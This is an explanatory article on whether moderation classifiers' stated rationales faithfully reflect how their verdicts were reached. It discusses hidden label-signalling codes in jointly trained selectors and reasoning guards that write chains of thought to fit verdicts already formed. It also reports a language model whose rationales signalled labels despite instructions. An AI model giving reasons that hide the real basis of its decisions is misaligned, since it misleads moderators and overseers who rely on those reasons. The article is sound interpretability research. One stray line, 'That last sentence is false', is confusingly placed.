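# Whether a content classifier's stated rationale explains its decision or justifies it afterwards

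## What it means to explain a moderation verdict rather than justify it

A content classifier is a program that decides whether a text breaks a set of written rules, called the policy. Social media platforms run classifiers on posts, and companies that offer chatbots run them on users' prompts and the chatbots' replies. The classifier's decision, such as "hateful" or "not hateful", is called the verdict. Early systems returned a verdict and little else. In *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) knew of only one earlier abuse detector that also gave its reasons, which it did by returning the labelled posts most similar to the new one. Classifiers increasingly state a reason, or rationale, with each verdict, but a program can produce a good rationale without having used it to reach the verdict.

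Calabrese and colleagues' paper, which introduced a dataset of annotated posts called PLEAD, opens with the example post "Artists are parasites". Suppose that a classifier flags it as hate speech. The rationale could be a set of highlighted words, each scored for how much it weighed in the verdict, and "parasites" might score highest. It could be a set of filled slots for the elements that a rule requires: a target ("Artists"), a dehumanising comparison ("are parasites") and a protected characteristic. It could also be the name of the violated rule, such as "Dehumanisation", or free text, such as "This post dehumanises a protected group." The slot-filling approach calls the violated rule the "intent", which is different from what the poster meant. Platform policies often consider the poster's meaning, but detection models typically do not capture it, according to *The unappreciated role of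 intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*.

That last sentence is false. The policy in the example, which follows Facebook's Community Standards, forbids dehumanising comparisons that target a group for its protected characteristics. These include race, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sex, serious disease and immigration status, but not profession. The post, though insulting, therefore does not violate this rule.

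The classifier got the post wrong, but its sentence may still explain why it flagged the post. Two classifiers could both flag the post and return the same sentence. The first has learned to flag nearly any post that contains the word "parasites", and a separate text generator then writes a reason based on the post and the verdict. That sentence is a post-hoc justification, because protected groups played no part in reaching the verdict. The second classifier looks for a target, a comparison and a protected characteristic, and follows a fixed rule that a post with all three is a violation. It wrongly counts "Artists" as a protected characteristic. Its sentence is an explanation, because that mistake produced the verdict.

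The second classifier's rationale accurately describes how the classifier reached its verdict, but it is wrong about the post. Such a rationale is useful to anyone who wants to fix the classifier, because it shows that emptying the third slot would remove the flag.

### Explanation and justification

Calabrese and colleagues rely on a distinction that Biran and Cotton (2017) drew in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a justification "explains why a decision is good" but does not necessarily aim to describe how the decision came about. Miller adds that the two may differ in practice because someone who gives a reason to win trust may care more about persuading than about conveying the true cause. A platform has this purpose when it wants a user to accept a removal, even if the user wants to know what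 happened.

Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, observe that users of older, rule-based expert systems could often follow the chain of rules and decide whether the conclusion held, so an account of how the system worked also served as an argument for its answer. With machine learning, however, a list of a model's numerical weights may be an accurate account of a verdict and still give a moderator no grounds for accepting it.

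Biran and McKeown's remedy was a short text about the evidence instead of the model. For a simple linear classifier, they computed each feature's effect on the case (its weight times its value) and its usual importance (its weight times its average value for that class), then turned the comparison into sentences about expected, exceptional or missing evidence. In a test on stock price predictions, people who saw the text with a chart agreed with the classifier slightly less often than people who saw only the prediction (81% against 85%), but the precision of their decisions was higher (68% against 57%). So a justification need not be fabricated, and it can help people reject bad advice. However, this justification drew on the classifier's real weights, and nothing comparable connects the first imagined classifier's sentence to the word that triggered its flag.

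*The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) lists researchers who treat "explanation" and "justification" as synonyms and others who distinguish them. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which takes a legal approach, makes explanation a part of justification. A decision-maker first identifies the factors that led to the decision and then shows that it was right, so a good justification contains a true explanation. Biran and Cotton's usage allows a good justification to contain no true explanation, and this possibility is the one that matters for classifiers.

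### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately a rationale reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Unlike Biran and Cotton's two purposes, these are two scales, and a rationale can score high on one and low on the other. Their own illustration, a generator that learns to write reasons from examples that people wrote, is close to the first imagined classifier. Such training teaches the generator to write what a person would have said, not to report what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a forecast of reoffending together with a convincing but unfaithful reason, and believes it is the model's actual reason.

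Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, or by comparing the highlighted words with the words that people marked, but faithfulness is much harder to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge it by reading the rationale, since a person who already understood the model would not need one. They also reject judging it against human-provided correct labels, because a wrong verdict needs explaining as much as a right one.

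Moderation research does not always separate plausibility from faithfulness. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), annotators see a post, the highlighted words and the predicted label, then give separate scores from 1 to 5 for plausibility and faithfulness. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, both scores measure plausibility. In *HateXScore*, Hu and Lee (2026) grade written rationales on four points: an explicit conclusion, quoted words that causally affect the verdict, a protected group that the chosen policy recognises, and consistency among these elements. Only the second point concerns the classifier, so a rationale written after the verdict could score perfectly on the other three. Hu and Lee's scores also agreed strongly with human raters, which is good evidence that the scores track sound argument but weak evidence that they track faithfulness.

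The earlier *Tackling Online Abuse* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2019) also described explanation in terms of facts about the post. It proposed that an explainable abuse detector should establish abusive intent, point to the abusive language and identify the target.

### Why a correct verdict settles neither question

A classifier's accuracy does not show that its rationales are faithful, because it can reach the right verdict for reasons other than those it states. If one word of the example is changed to make it "Immigrants are parasites", both imagined classifiers return the correct verdict, and the stated rationale about a protected group is now true as well. From the first classifier, that rationale is still a post-hoc justification, because the word "parasites" alone determined its verdict, as before.

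Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, wrote 3,728 short test posts for hate speech classifiers. Of these, 62 direct abuse at groups that their definition of hate speech does not protect, such as "Artists are parasites to our society". Two versions of BERT, a language model that they had trained on hate speech data, correctly labelled 35.5% and 59.7% of these 62 posts as not hateful. Perspective, a commercial tool from Google Jigsaw, got 62.9% right. A fourth classifier, Two Hat's SiftNinja, scored 98.4%, but it called nearly everything harmless, including 90% of the explicitly dehumanising posts about protected groups. If someone had added a note to its verdict on the artists post saying that the policy does not protect professions, the note would have been correct but would have had nothing to do with how SiftNinja reached the verdict.

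Language models have often made errors on the same posts. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates of 58.9% for Llama-3 and 54.2% for Flan-T5, both now old models, averaged over different definitions of hate speech. Similar test suites are still used on newer systems, as in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), an audit of four commercial language models. Röttger and colleagues warn, however, that a good score shows only the absence of a particular weakness, and that even a bad score gives only indirect evidence of what caused it.

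To tell the two imagined classifiers apart, we need a post on which they differ, such as "Parasites live in the gut." The first classifier flags it, and the second lets it through because the post has no human target.

### Two senses of "post-hoc"

In much of the technical literature, "post-hoc" is a neutral term for applying a technique to a finished model to find out why it gave a certain output. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) uses the word this way, and *Techniques for Interpretable ML* contrasts such methods with models that are readable by design. Readable models may lose some accuracy, while post-hoc methods leave the original model unchanged but give only approximate explanations.

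Word-importance scores are post-hoc in this sense, and they can be faithful. They amount to a claim about which words moved the verdict, and a researcher can test the claim by deleting words. Write f(x) for the score that a classifier gives to "hateful" on post x, and r for the highlighted words. Two common measures are then:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

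Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Artists are parasites" scores 0.90, that the score falls to 0.15 without "parasites", and that "parasites" alone scores 0.85. Comprehensiveness, the drop when the highlighted word is removed, is 0.75, and sufficiency, the drop when only that word is kept, is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count in favour of the highlighting. For the first imagined classifier, they would show that the highlighted word drove the verdict and that the fluent sentence next to it does not describe what did. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, a graded form of comprehensiveness correlated at −0.28 with agreement between the model's highlights and human ones, so the words people would choose are a poor guide to the words that matter to the model's score.

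The deletion test assumes that each part of the input contributes independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify as a weak point. That assumption is a bad fit for a rule against dehumanising protected groups. Neither "immigrants" nor "parasites" breaks the rule alone, so a classifier that applied the rule properly would respond to the combination, which scores for single words cannot fully express.

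The other sense of "post-hoc" is an accusation that the reasons were composed to suit a decision already made. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds this view of much human moral argument. As *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) summarises it, the reasons people give when asked to justify a decision do not accurately reflect what caused it, although they can influence later decisions once other people repeat and debate them. The generator attached to the first imagined classifier is post-hoc in this sense. Its text comes after the verdict, as importance scores do, but is not based on any examination of how the verdict arose.

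A rationale is therefore not unfaithful just because it was produced after the verdict. The order of computation still matters, and Calabrese and colleagues chose theirs with Biran and Cotton's distinction in mind. Their system fills the slots first and then derives the verdict from them by a fixed rule. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want tests, because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. They expect no rationale to be completely faithful, since any summary of a computation leaves something out, so they ask whether it is faithful enough for its use, perhaps only on some kinds of input. In moderation, that could mean trusting a highlighting method on posts with slurs but not on posts that quote abuse to condemn it.

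### Who needs which property

A developer looking for faults needs a faithful rationale, especially when the verdict is wrong. A developer who reads that the classifier flagged the artists post because it dehumanises a protected group would check how the system recognises protected groups. For the first imagined classifier, that check would be wasted effort because the fault lies with a single word. Even a faithful rationale may not reveal the fault the developer is looking for. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) compared methods of highlighting words in online comments and found no clear link between how faithful a method was and how well it exposed racial bias. One reason is that the faithfulness measures cover every word in the comment, while the bias measure covers only words for social groups.

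A moderator with the post and the policy at hand can see that artists are not on the list without knowing anything about the model. The most helpful rationale makes specific claims about the post that the moderator can check quickly. Speed matters because *Explainability and Hate Speech*, by Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, describes the volume of content as a bottleneck. An unfaithful rationale can still help if it is true of the post. The danger is in borderline cases, where highlighted words support both the decision and the reviewer's trust in the classifier, according to *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026). A moderator who treats a persuasive reason as evidence that the classifier understood the post is in the same position as Jacovi and Goldberg's judge.

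When a user appeals, both the truth of the stated reason and its faithfulness to the classifier's decision can matter. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* singles out challenge and appeal as occasions when a person needs to know how an automated decision came about. The user who posted "Artists are parasites" can easily answer the stated reason, because artists are not a protected group. That answer removes the basis of the second classifier's verdict. It is equally correct against the first classifier but changes nothing, because the word "parasites" would still be there if the classifier ran again. The appeal fares better before a human reviewer who holds the platform to the reason it gave, which is one purpose that legal duties to give reasons can serve. The user then wins by showing that the justification is bad, whatever the classifier computed.

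## What the order of computation can and cannot guarantee

Calabrese and colleagues had two reasons for filling the slots before computing the verdict. They wanted an explanation rather than a justification, and they saw that a model predicting the slots and the violated rule side by side might produce contradictory answers. Both arguments concern the system's design, so a reader can check them without experimental results.

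Let x be the post, r the rationale and y the verdict, and let p(y | x) be the probability that a system returns verdict y for post x. Most systems follow one of four designs:

- Pipeline: produce r from x, then y from r alone, so that p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) × p(y | r).
- Verdict first: produce y from x, then r from x and y, so that p(r, y | x) = p(y | x) × p(r | x, y).
- Joint prediction, in its simplest form: read x once, then produce r and y separately from that shared reading, so that p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) × p(y | x).
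- Rationale first, with the post in view: produce r from x, then y from x and r together, so that p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r).

In a pipeline, the post can affect the verdict only through the rationale. In the verdict-first design and in simple joint prediction, the rationale has no effect on the verdict, so an engineer could delete the part that writes it without changing any verdicts. When the rationale comes first but the verdict is also computed from the post, the post can affect the verdict through the rationale, directly, or both. The direct route is a bypass, and the formula doesn't determine how much it affects the verdict.

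### How joint prediction can contradict itself

A network can process a post once and pass the result to two output layers, one for the verdict and one for the rationale. Training pushes both layers towards correct answers, and because they receive the same input, they will usually agree. But for any one post, neither layer's output depends on the other's.

Suppose that for a borderline post the verdict layer gives "hateful" a probability of 0.6, and the rationale layer independently gives a probability of 0.6 to finding the evidence that the policy requires. If the system draws each output at random according to these probabilities, there are four possible results:

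- "hateful" with the evidence: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- "hateful" without the evidence: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- "not hateful" with the evidence: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- "not hateful" without the evidence: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

The outputs disagree 48% of the time, even though both layers assign the same probability to the same answer. When both probabilities equal p, the rate of disagreement is 2p(1 − p), which falls to 18% at p = 0.9 and about 2% at p = 0.99. Contradictions are therefore most common on borderline posts, where a rationale is most useful to a moderator.

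A system can avoid the randomness by always returning each layer's most likely value. In this example, it would return "hateful" with the evidence, which removes the contradiction, but other posts can still produce one. For "Artists are parasites", the verdict layer might give "hateful" a probability of 0.6 because of the word "parasites", while the rationale layer gives a probability of 0.6 to there being no protected characteristic. The system would then always return "hateful" with a target, a dehumanising comparison and no protected characteristic, a combination the policy does not allow.

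The most likely verdict can contradict the most likely slot values even when the two layers have learned exactly compatible things. If each of a post's three slots has a filler with probability 0.75, independently of the others, then all three are filled with probability 0.75³, or about 0.42. If the verdict layer gives "hateful" that same probability, the most likely values are three filled slots and the verdict "not hateful". A real advantage of the pipeline is that it avoids this contradiction by using a fixed rule to compute the verdict from the chosen slots. But here the rule would return "hateful" for a post that, by the model's own probabilities, more likely than not complies with the policy.

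### Why agreement is not faithfulness

The simplest way to keep a rationale from contradicting the verdict is to generate the rationale with the verdict as input. A verdict-first system can then produce a matching reason every time. The imagined classifier that flags nearly any post containing "parasites" works this way, but its reasons are still post-hoc justifications.

A language model that writes its verdict and rationale as one text can make the two agree, because whichever comes second can take account of the first. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out that a large model trained both to label and to imitate human rationales could learn to do each well without relying on shared information, so they treat a link between the two outputs as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A contradiction is more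 informative than agreement. If a system returns "hateful" but leaves a slot in its rationale empty, either the rationale omits part of what produced the verdict or the system is not applying the policy.

Even a complete record of a system's verdicts and rationales would not show which it produced first. If x is the content, y the verdict and r the rationale, the product rule of probability gives p(y | x) × p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r). So for any verdict-first system, there is a possible rationale-first system that returns the same verdict-rationale pairs at the same rates. To tell them apart, someone has to intervene, for example by replacing the rationale and checking whether the verdict changes.

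Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, compared several of these orders on common-sense questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They scored rationales by how much they helped an observer predict the model's answer, correcting for rationales that give the answer away. Models that wrote rationales after seeing an answer scored higher than models that saw only the question. Seeing an answer plausibly makes it easier to write a rationale that helps an observer predict it, but the scores don't measure whether the rationale produced the answer.

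The design that came closest to human-written rationales in this comparison was a hybrid. It generates one rationale for each possible answer, and a classifier then reads the question with each rationale and chooses an answer. In moderation, it would generate one rationale for "hateful" and one for "not hateful" before the classifier chose a label. Each rationale argues for a conclusion fixed in advance, but because the classifier reads it before choosing, a rationale written to support a verdict can still influence that verdict.

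### The bypass in reasoning guards

A reasoning guard can still use the post when it writes the label, even though its output, a chain of thought followed by a label, looks like that of a pipeline. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) therefore gives the last step as p(y | x, r), the probability of label y given post x and chain of thought r. If the label depended only on the chain of thought, this term would reduce to p(y | r) and the guard would be a pipeline. The term would reduce to p(y | x) if the label did not depend on the chain of thought, and the guard would then be making two separate predictions in sequence.

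Na describes another possibility, in which the guard forms an implicit verdict from the post alone, writes a chain of thought that fits it, and then derives the final verdict from the chain. The usual training encourages this. The guard first learns from written reasoning that supports the correct verdict, and a second stage rewards reasoning whose verdict matches the correct one. The final verdict may then depend so heavily on the chain that replacing the chain would change it, even though the chain itself depends on a verdict already reached. The chain adds no information beyond what is in the post, though it could still make the verdict easier to work out.

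### What the pipeline's guarantee covers

In a pipeline, the first step produces a rationale r = g(x) from the post x, and the second computes the verdict f(r) from the rationale alone. The verdict is therefore f(g(x)), and two posts with the same rationale must get the same verdict. This guarantee covers only f, the step from rationale to verdict. It does not cover how g, which reads the whole post, determines what goes into the rationale.

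There is reason to suspect that g makes its own decision. Wiegreffe and colleagues note the objection that pipelines seem backwards, since they write a rationale before settling what it is a rationale for. A generator that never sees a label has to predict one implicitly, and in their experiments it did this rather badly. They trained a separate model on human rationales for common-sense questions with three possible answers. It picked the correct answer 85% of the time from human rationales, 62% from rationales by a model that also predicted the answer, and 53% from rationales by a generator trained without answers.

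Most research on this problem concerns rationales made of highlighted words. A selector picks a few words from the text, and a predictor sees only those words and returns the verdict. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) cites an advantage of this design: the words left out are certain to contribute nothing to the prediction. This is true of the predictor's step but not of the whole system, because the words left out may have determined which words the selector picked.

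### How a selector can signal its decision

Developers often train the selector and predictor together and reward them for getting the label right with few words. This training can produce a code in which the selector's choice of words signals the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019) gives a minimal example in which the selector passes on the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other, so the predictor can identify the label from the word's position alone.

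Suppose that a moderation system learns to pass on the last word for "hateful" and the first word for "not hateful":

- "Immigrants are parasites": the selector passes on "parasites" from the end, and the predictor returns "hateful".
- "Artists are parasites": the selector passes on "Artists" from the start, and the predictor returns "not hateful".
- "Parasites live in the gut": the selector passes on "Parasites" from the start, and the predictor returns "not hateful".

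All three verdicts are correct. A moderator who sees "parasites" highlighted in the hateful post will probably think it a good reason for the verdict, but the same word accompanies the opposite verdict on the post about the gut. The selector made the decision using the whole post, and the highlighted word conveyed only the result.

A single highlighted word is enough for such a code, because it can be in any of 20 positions in a 20-word post and a yes-or-no verdict needs only two. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many input features as labels, a jointly trained selector and predictor that are penalised for each selected feature will do best by selecting at most one. In the paper's demonstration, such a pair recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel.

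Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea into a definition. Selection signals the label if it carries information about the label beyond the selected words themselves. Suppose half of all posts ending in "parasites" are hateful. Someone who knows only a post's last word would put the probability that it is hateful at 0.5, but someone who also knows that the selector in the example chose to pass that word on would put it at 1. In symbols, the selection signals the label y when p(y | words, selector chose them) differs from p(y | words).

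Real systems show signs of signalling, though most of the evidence comes from reviews and news, not moderation. Yu and colleagues trained a selector and predictor on descriptions of how beers look, and strictly limited the number of words the selector could highlight. The selector tended to pick colour words, perhaps because most reviews begin with the colour, so it had plenty of these words to divide between the two labels. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model given the full text.

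In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tried to predict a system's verdict on film reviews from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. They were right 69% of the time for one jointly trained system and 54% for a system whose two parts were trained separately, compared with 50% for guessing. They caution that this shows only that the pattern of positions contains information about the verdict, not that the predictor uses it.

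Liu and colleagues studied how such codes might start. They had a selector pick about 10% of each beer review more or less at random, and trained a predictor on the fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. The fragments therefore contained little real evidence, and the new predictor had learned accidental links between text and labels, which did not carry over well to new reviews. In joint training, however, the selector is rewarded for choosing whatever the predictor responds to, so an accidental link can become a code.

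A selector can also control the verdict without any code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review in which the writer praises a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative and then passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor also outputs "negative", and the highlighted word looks like a sensible reason. Yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the verdict. A developer might encourage this by training the selector to imitate human highlights, since people avoid giving reasons that sound prejudiced. A moderation system could similarly flag a post for mentioning immigrants but highlight only a rude word.

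A fixed rule for deriving the verdict from the rationale removes part of the problem. If people write the rule in advance, training cannot make it treat a full stop as meaning "hateful". But a rule like the one Calabrese and colleagues use checks only whether the required slots are filled, not whether the fillers belong there. A model that has already classified a post as hateful because of the word "parasites" could put "Artists" in the slot for a protected characteristic, and the rule would return "hateful". Their slot-filling model sometimes inserted a word that was not in the post, such as "women" for "couples", which they attributed to stereotypes in the data.

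The output would be the same as that of the imagined classifier that wrongly believes artists are a protected group, but here the mistake about artists would result from a hidden verdict rather than cause the verdict. The post "I love artists" could tell the two apart. A model with the mistaken belief would still mark artists as protected, while a model that fills the slot only to complete a violation should not, because the post contains no violation.

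### Remedies for signalling

Yu and colleagues added a second predictor that reads only the words left out. The selector loses reward if this predictor does well, so it can no longer leave out the real evidence and select words that merely encode the label. They tested this on a selector that predicts the label before it picks any words, an order that makes such signalling easier. Without the second predictor, 68% of the words the selector highlighted in beer reviews matched human highlights. Adding it raised the figure to 86% and lowered accuracy by about one point. They credit Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) with independently building a similar system to find personal attacks in social media posts.

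Even when the input left out of a rationale is uninformative, the rationale isn't guaranteed to explain the decision. Puli and colleagues construct a case with three yes-or-no features, in which the third determines whether the label follows the first or the second. If a selector shows whichever of those two matters and hides the other features, what it hides is uninformative, but its choice reveals the value of the third feature. In moderation, that third feature could be a cue that the post is quoting someone. The selector might highlight the insult when the poster means it and the poster's comment when the insult is a quotation, without showing the cue that distinguished the two cases.

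Jethani and colleagues keep the predictor from learning the code by training it on random subsets of the input, whose selection carries no message. The same kind of predictor can check other systems' rationales, a method they call EVAL-X. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that this check can miss rationales made by choosing words according to how strongly they are associated with the predicted label, without examining how the model used the text. On film reviews, ten-token rationales made this way scored 83.7% on the check, enough to escape detection.

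Puli and colleagues proved that only a rationale that does not signal can get the best possible score on EVAL-X, but that below this maximum a signalling rationale can outscore a non-signalling one. A limit on length usually keeps rationales below the maximum. Puli and colleagues also developed another score, STRIPE-X, and proved that it always ranks non-signalling rationales above signalling ones. They used it to find signalling in rationales that a language model wrote for film reviews, even though they had instructed the model to avoid it.

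As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose an attacker that searches each text for fragments that make the predictor return the wrong label. If the predictor has come to treat a full stop as meaning "positive", the attacker can select the full stop from a negative review. They then train the predictor to treat such fragments as uninformative. The attacks often succeeded against an ordinary system, but after this training they worked only about half the time, the rate expected by chance. Overlap with human highlights also rose by up to nine points, although overlap measures plausibility.

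Jacovi and Goldberg instead have the predictor read the whole text and return a verdict before a selector picks some words. The system then checks that the predictor returns the same verdict from those words alone. They therefore give up the claim that the highlighted words came before the verdict, but signalling cannot influence a verdict that already exists. The rationale also doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas three systems that select words first made between 13% and 22% more errors on film reviews than comparable models that read the whole text.

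This design produces the verdict before the rationale, but the system has checked that the words in the rationale are enough for this predictor to return this verdict. They may not be everything that influenced it. Many different selections of words may pass the same check, so choosing one over the others still needs a separate reason.

### When the rationale is not enough

Closing the bypass also limits the verdict to what the rationale contains. Wiegreffe and colleagues give the example of a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The human rationale, that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, was written to be read alongside the question, but a pipeline's second model is not given the question. On a version of the task with five possible answers, a model given only human-written rationales was right 69% of the time, and one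 also given the question was right 81% of the time. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the gap was only about one point, probably because people had been told to write self-contained rationales.

Moderation rationales can fall short in the same way. "Compares immigrants to parasites" is true both of a post that makes the comparison and of one that quotes it to condemn it. A pipeline can tell the two posts apart only if the rationale also records the author's stance, so its designers have to foresee every fact that a policy exception depends on.

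## Systems that compute the verdict from the evidence they report

Calabrese and colleagues' 2022 pipeline for detecting hate speech has a separate slot for the stance of a post's author. The pipeline uses a fixed rule that anyone can check by hand, so it is easy to see which parts of the rationale the verdict depends on.

### Turning a policy into slots

Social media companies give their moderators detailed guidelines, but most classifiers learn only from posts labelled abusive or not abusive. Calabrese and colleagues point out that even a person would struggle to learn a policy this way. Someone who knows only that "Immigrants are parasites" is abusive and "I love artists" is not can't tell how to label "Artists are parasites". With two more examples, "I hate immigrants" (abusive) and "I hate artists" (not abusive), they might guess the right answer, but they might also conclude that the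 word "immigrants" makes a post abusive.

The researchers therefore took a hate speech codebook from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, and turned its rules into intents with slots:

| Intent | Slots that a violation must fill |
|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | target, protected characteristic, dehumanising comparison |
| Threatening | target, protected characteristic, threatening speech |
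| Derogation | target, protected characteristic, derogatory opinion |
| Pro hate crime | hate entity, support |

They merged a further rule, on implicit abuse, into derogation. Let S be the set of slots that the system fills for a post, and Sᵢ the set that intent i requires. The verdict is "hateful" if S contains all of Sᵢ for at least one intent and does not contain an extra slot called negative stance, which is the exception for counter speech. "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" fills every slot for derogation but also fills the negative stance slot, because the author rejects the insult, so the verdict is "not hateful".

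To train and test the system, Calabrese and colleagues had crowdworkers mark the slots in 3,535 English posts, 900 of them not hateful. The dataset, PLEAD, is deliberately hard. Its posts come from an earlier project in which people tried to write posts that a classifier would get wrong, and many of the non-hateful ones lack just one slot or quote hate speech to reject it.

Three annotators marked each post, and they often chose different words. For derogatory opinions, the shared words averaged only 46% of the longer quotation. Yet an expert who reviewed half of the annotations approved about 93% of those for derogatory opinions, so different quotations can be equally good evidence for the same slot.

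### The sketch, the words and the rule

The system uses BART, a language model that reads one text and writes another. It processes a post in three steps:

1. BART reads the post and writes a sketch, which lists the slots but leaves them blank.
2. BART reads the post again together with the sketch and fills the blanks with words.
3. The fixed rule derives the intent, and with it the verdict, from the slots.

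For "Immigrants are parasites", the correct sketch has a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison. The second step fills the first two slots with "Immigrants" and the third with "are parasites". All the slots for dehumanisation are then full, so the verdict is "hateful". For "Artists are parasites", the correct sketch has only a target and a dehumanising comparison. No intent has all its slots filled, so the verdict is "not hateful".

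During training, BART receives a penalty with three parts:

L = L(sketch) + L(words) + L(intent)

The sketch and word penalties treat all mistakes alike, although only some change the verdict. Inventing a protected characteristic for "Artists are parasites" reverses the verdict, but it stays the same if the model invents a threat in a post that has no target. Calabrese and colleagues added the intent penalty to discourage mistakes that lead to the wrong intent. Two small network layers predict the intent from the probability of each slot appearing in the sketch.

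The researchers trained these layers on correct sketches and then froze them. If the layers had kept learning alongside BART, they might have learned to turn a bad sketch into the right intent, which would shrink the penalty without improving the sketch. Freezing them removes one opportunity for the label signalling described earlier, because the layers can't learn a private code. After training, the layers play no part in the verdict, which comes from the fixed rule.

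### Words that the verdict does not depend on

The rule checks only for filled slots. The code that Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) released is consistent with this, since it includes a lookup table from each intent to the fields that an annotation should contain. The sketch lists the slots before the second step looks for words, so the verdict is settled before the system quotes anything, as long as the second step keeps those slots.

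The pipeline's guarantee therefore covers the names of the slots but not the words in them. If someone replaced "Immigrants" with "bananas" in the protected characteristic slot, the rule would still return "hateful".

For one post about keeping foxes out because they steal food, the system filled the target slot with "apes", a word that isn't in the post. It put "they steal natural resources" in the slot for a dehumanising comparison and found no protected characteristic. Under the rule, a target and a comparison without a protected characteristic give "not hateful", which is the right verdict for a post about foxes. The rationale is faithful because those slots did produce the verdict, but it is false about the post.

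Calabrese and colleagues suggest restricting the second step to words from the post. That would rule out "apes", but not the earlier case of "Artists" as a protected characteristic.

### Results on PLEAD

The researchers compared the full system with simpler versions and with word taggers, which assign slots to each word directly. They also trained RoBERTa, a language model, as an ordinary classifier that returns only a verdict. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the system flags. A tree is exact if its intent, slots and words are all correct.

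| System | F1, hateful or not | F1, intent | Exact trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier (five runs) | 79.0–80.7 | – | – |
| BERT tagger | 76.77 | 52.35 | 0.00% |
| BART without a sketch | 62.89 | 51.78 | 5.95% |
| BART with a sketch | 69.46 | 55.07 | 13.60% |
| Full system, with the intent penalty | 74.84 | 57.17 | 13.88% |

The full system's verdicts were less accurate than the plain classifier's and slightly less accurate than the BERT tagger's, but its rationales were much better than the tagger's. When the tagger found the right slot, it scored only 25 for choosing the right words, compared with 62 for the full system. The tagger shows that verdicts can be fairly accurate even when most of the quoted words are wrong.

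The exact-tree rate of 13.88% is low, but annotators also rarely agreed on a whole tree. On posts that were not hateful, one annotator's tree exactly matched another's 21.59% of the time, and the full system's exact-tree rate was 14.16%.

Calabrese and colleagues argue that the plain classifier's higher score hides a problem. They trained RoBERTa five times, changing only the random starting point, and ran each version on diagnostic tests from HateCheck. Two versions had the same F1 score of 80.74, but one correctly passed 63% of positive sentences about social groups and the other only 23%. Two others tied at 79.04, but one got 72% of the tests on abuse of individuals right and the other 51%. Classifiers with equal overall scores had apparently learned different things from the same labels.

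The slot-filling system may be more consistent. The researchers examined 50 test posts and found similar kinds of mistakes in all five trained versions. However, they reported HateCheck results only for RoBERTa, so the two designs can't be compared on those tests.

They did run both on AAA, a test that alters posts to mislead classifiers that rely on particular words. The full system scored 45.83, while the five RoBERTa versions averaged about 49, so filling slots did not make the verdicts more robust on this test. The test is somewhat unfair to the system, because adding "#kill" to a harmless post that mentions a protected group can make it a real violation, and AAA still counts the original label as correct.

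### The cost in accuracy

Earlier pipelines often lost more accuracy. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed the selector-and-predictor design described earlier in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. The selector either picks a word or doesn't, so it is hard to improve by small adjustments. They instead trained it by trying random selections and reinforcing those that led to the right label. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) found this method unreliable in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. On one task, the system's F1 score ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 depending on the random starting point.

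Jain and colleagues avoided the problem by training the parts separately. They first train a model on full texts and calculate how important each word is to its prediction. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, and a new classifier learns to predict the label from these words alone. The table compares both methods with a model that reads the full text, using the better result where there were several versions:

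| Task (share of text kept) | Full text | Lei and colleagues' method | Jain and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Findings of medical trials (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Answers about a passage (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Training the parts separately reduced the largest loss from 20 points to nine. The nine-point loss was on single sentences, which averaged 17 words, so the classifier saw only three or four words of each.

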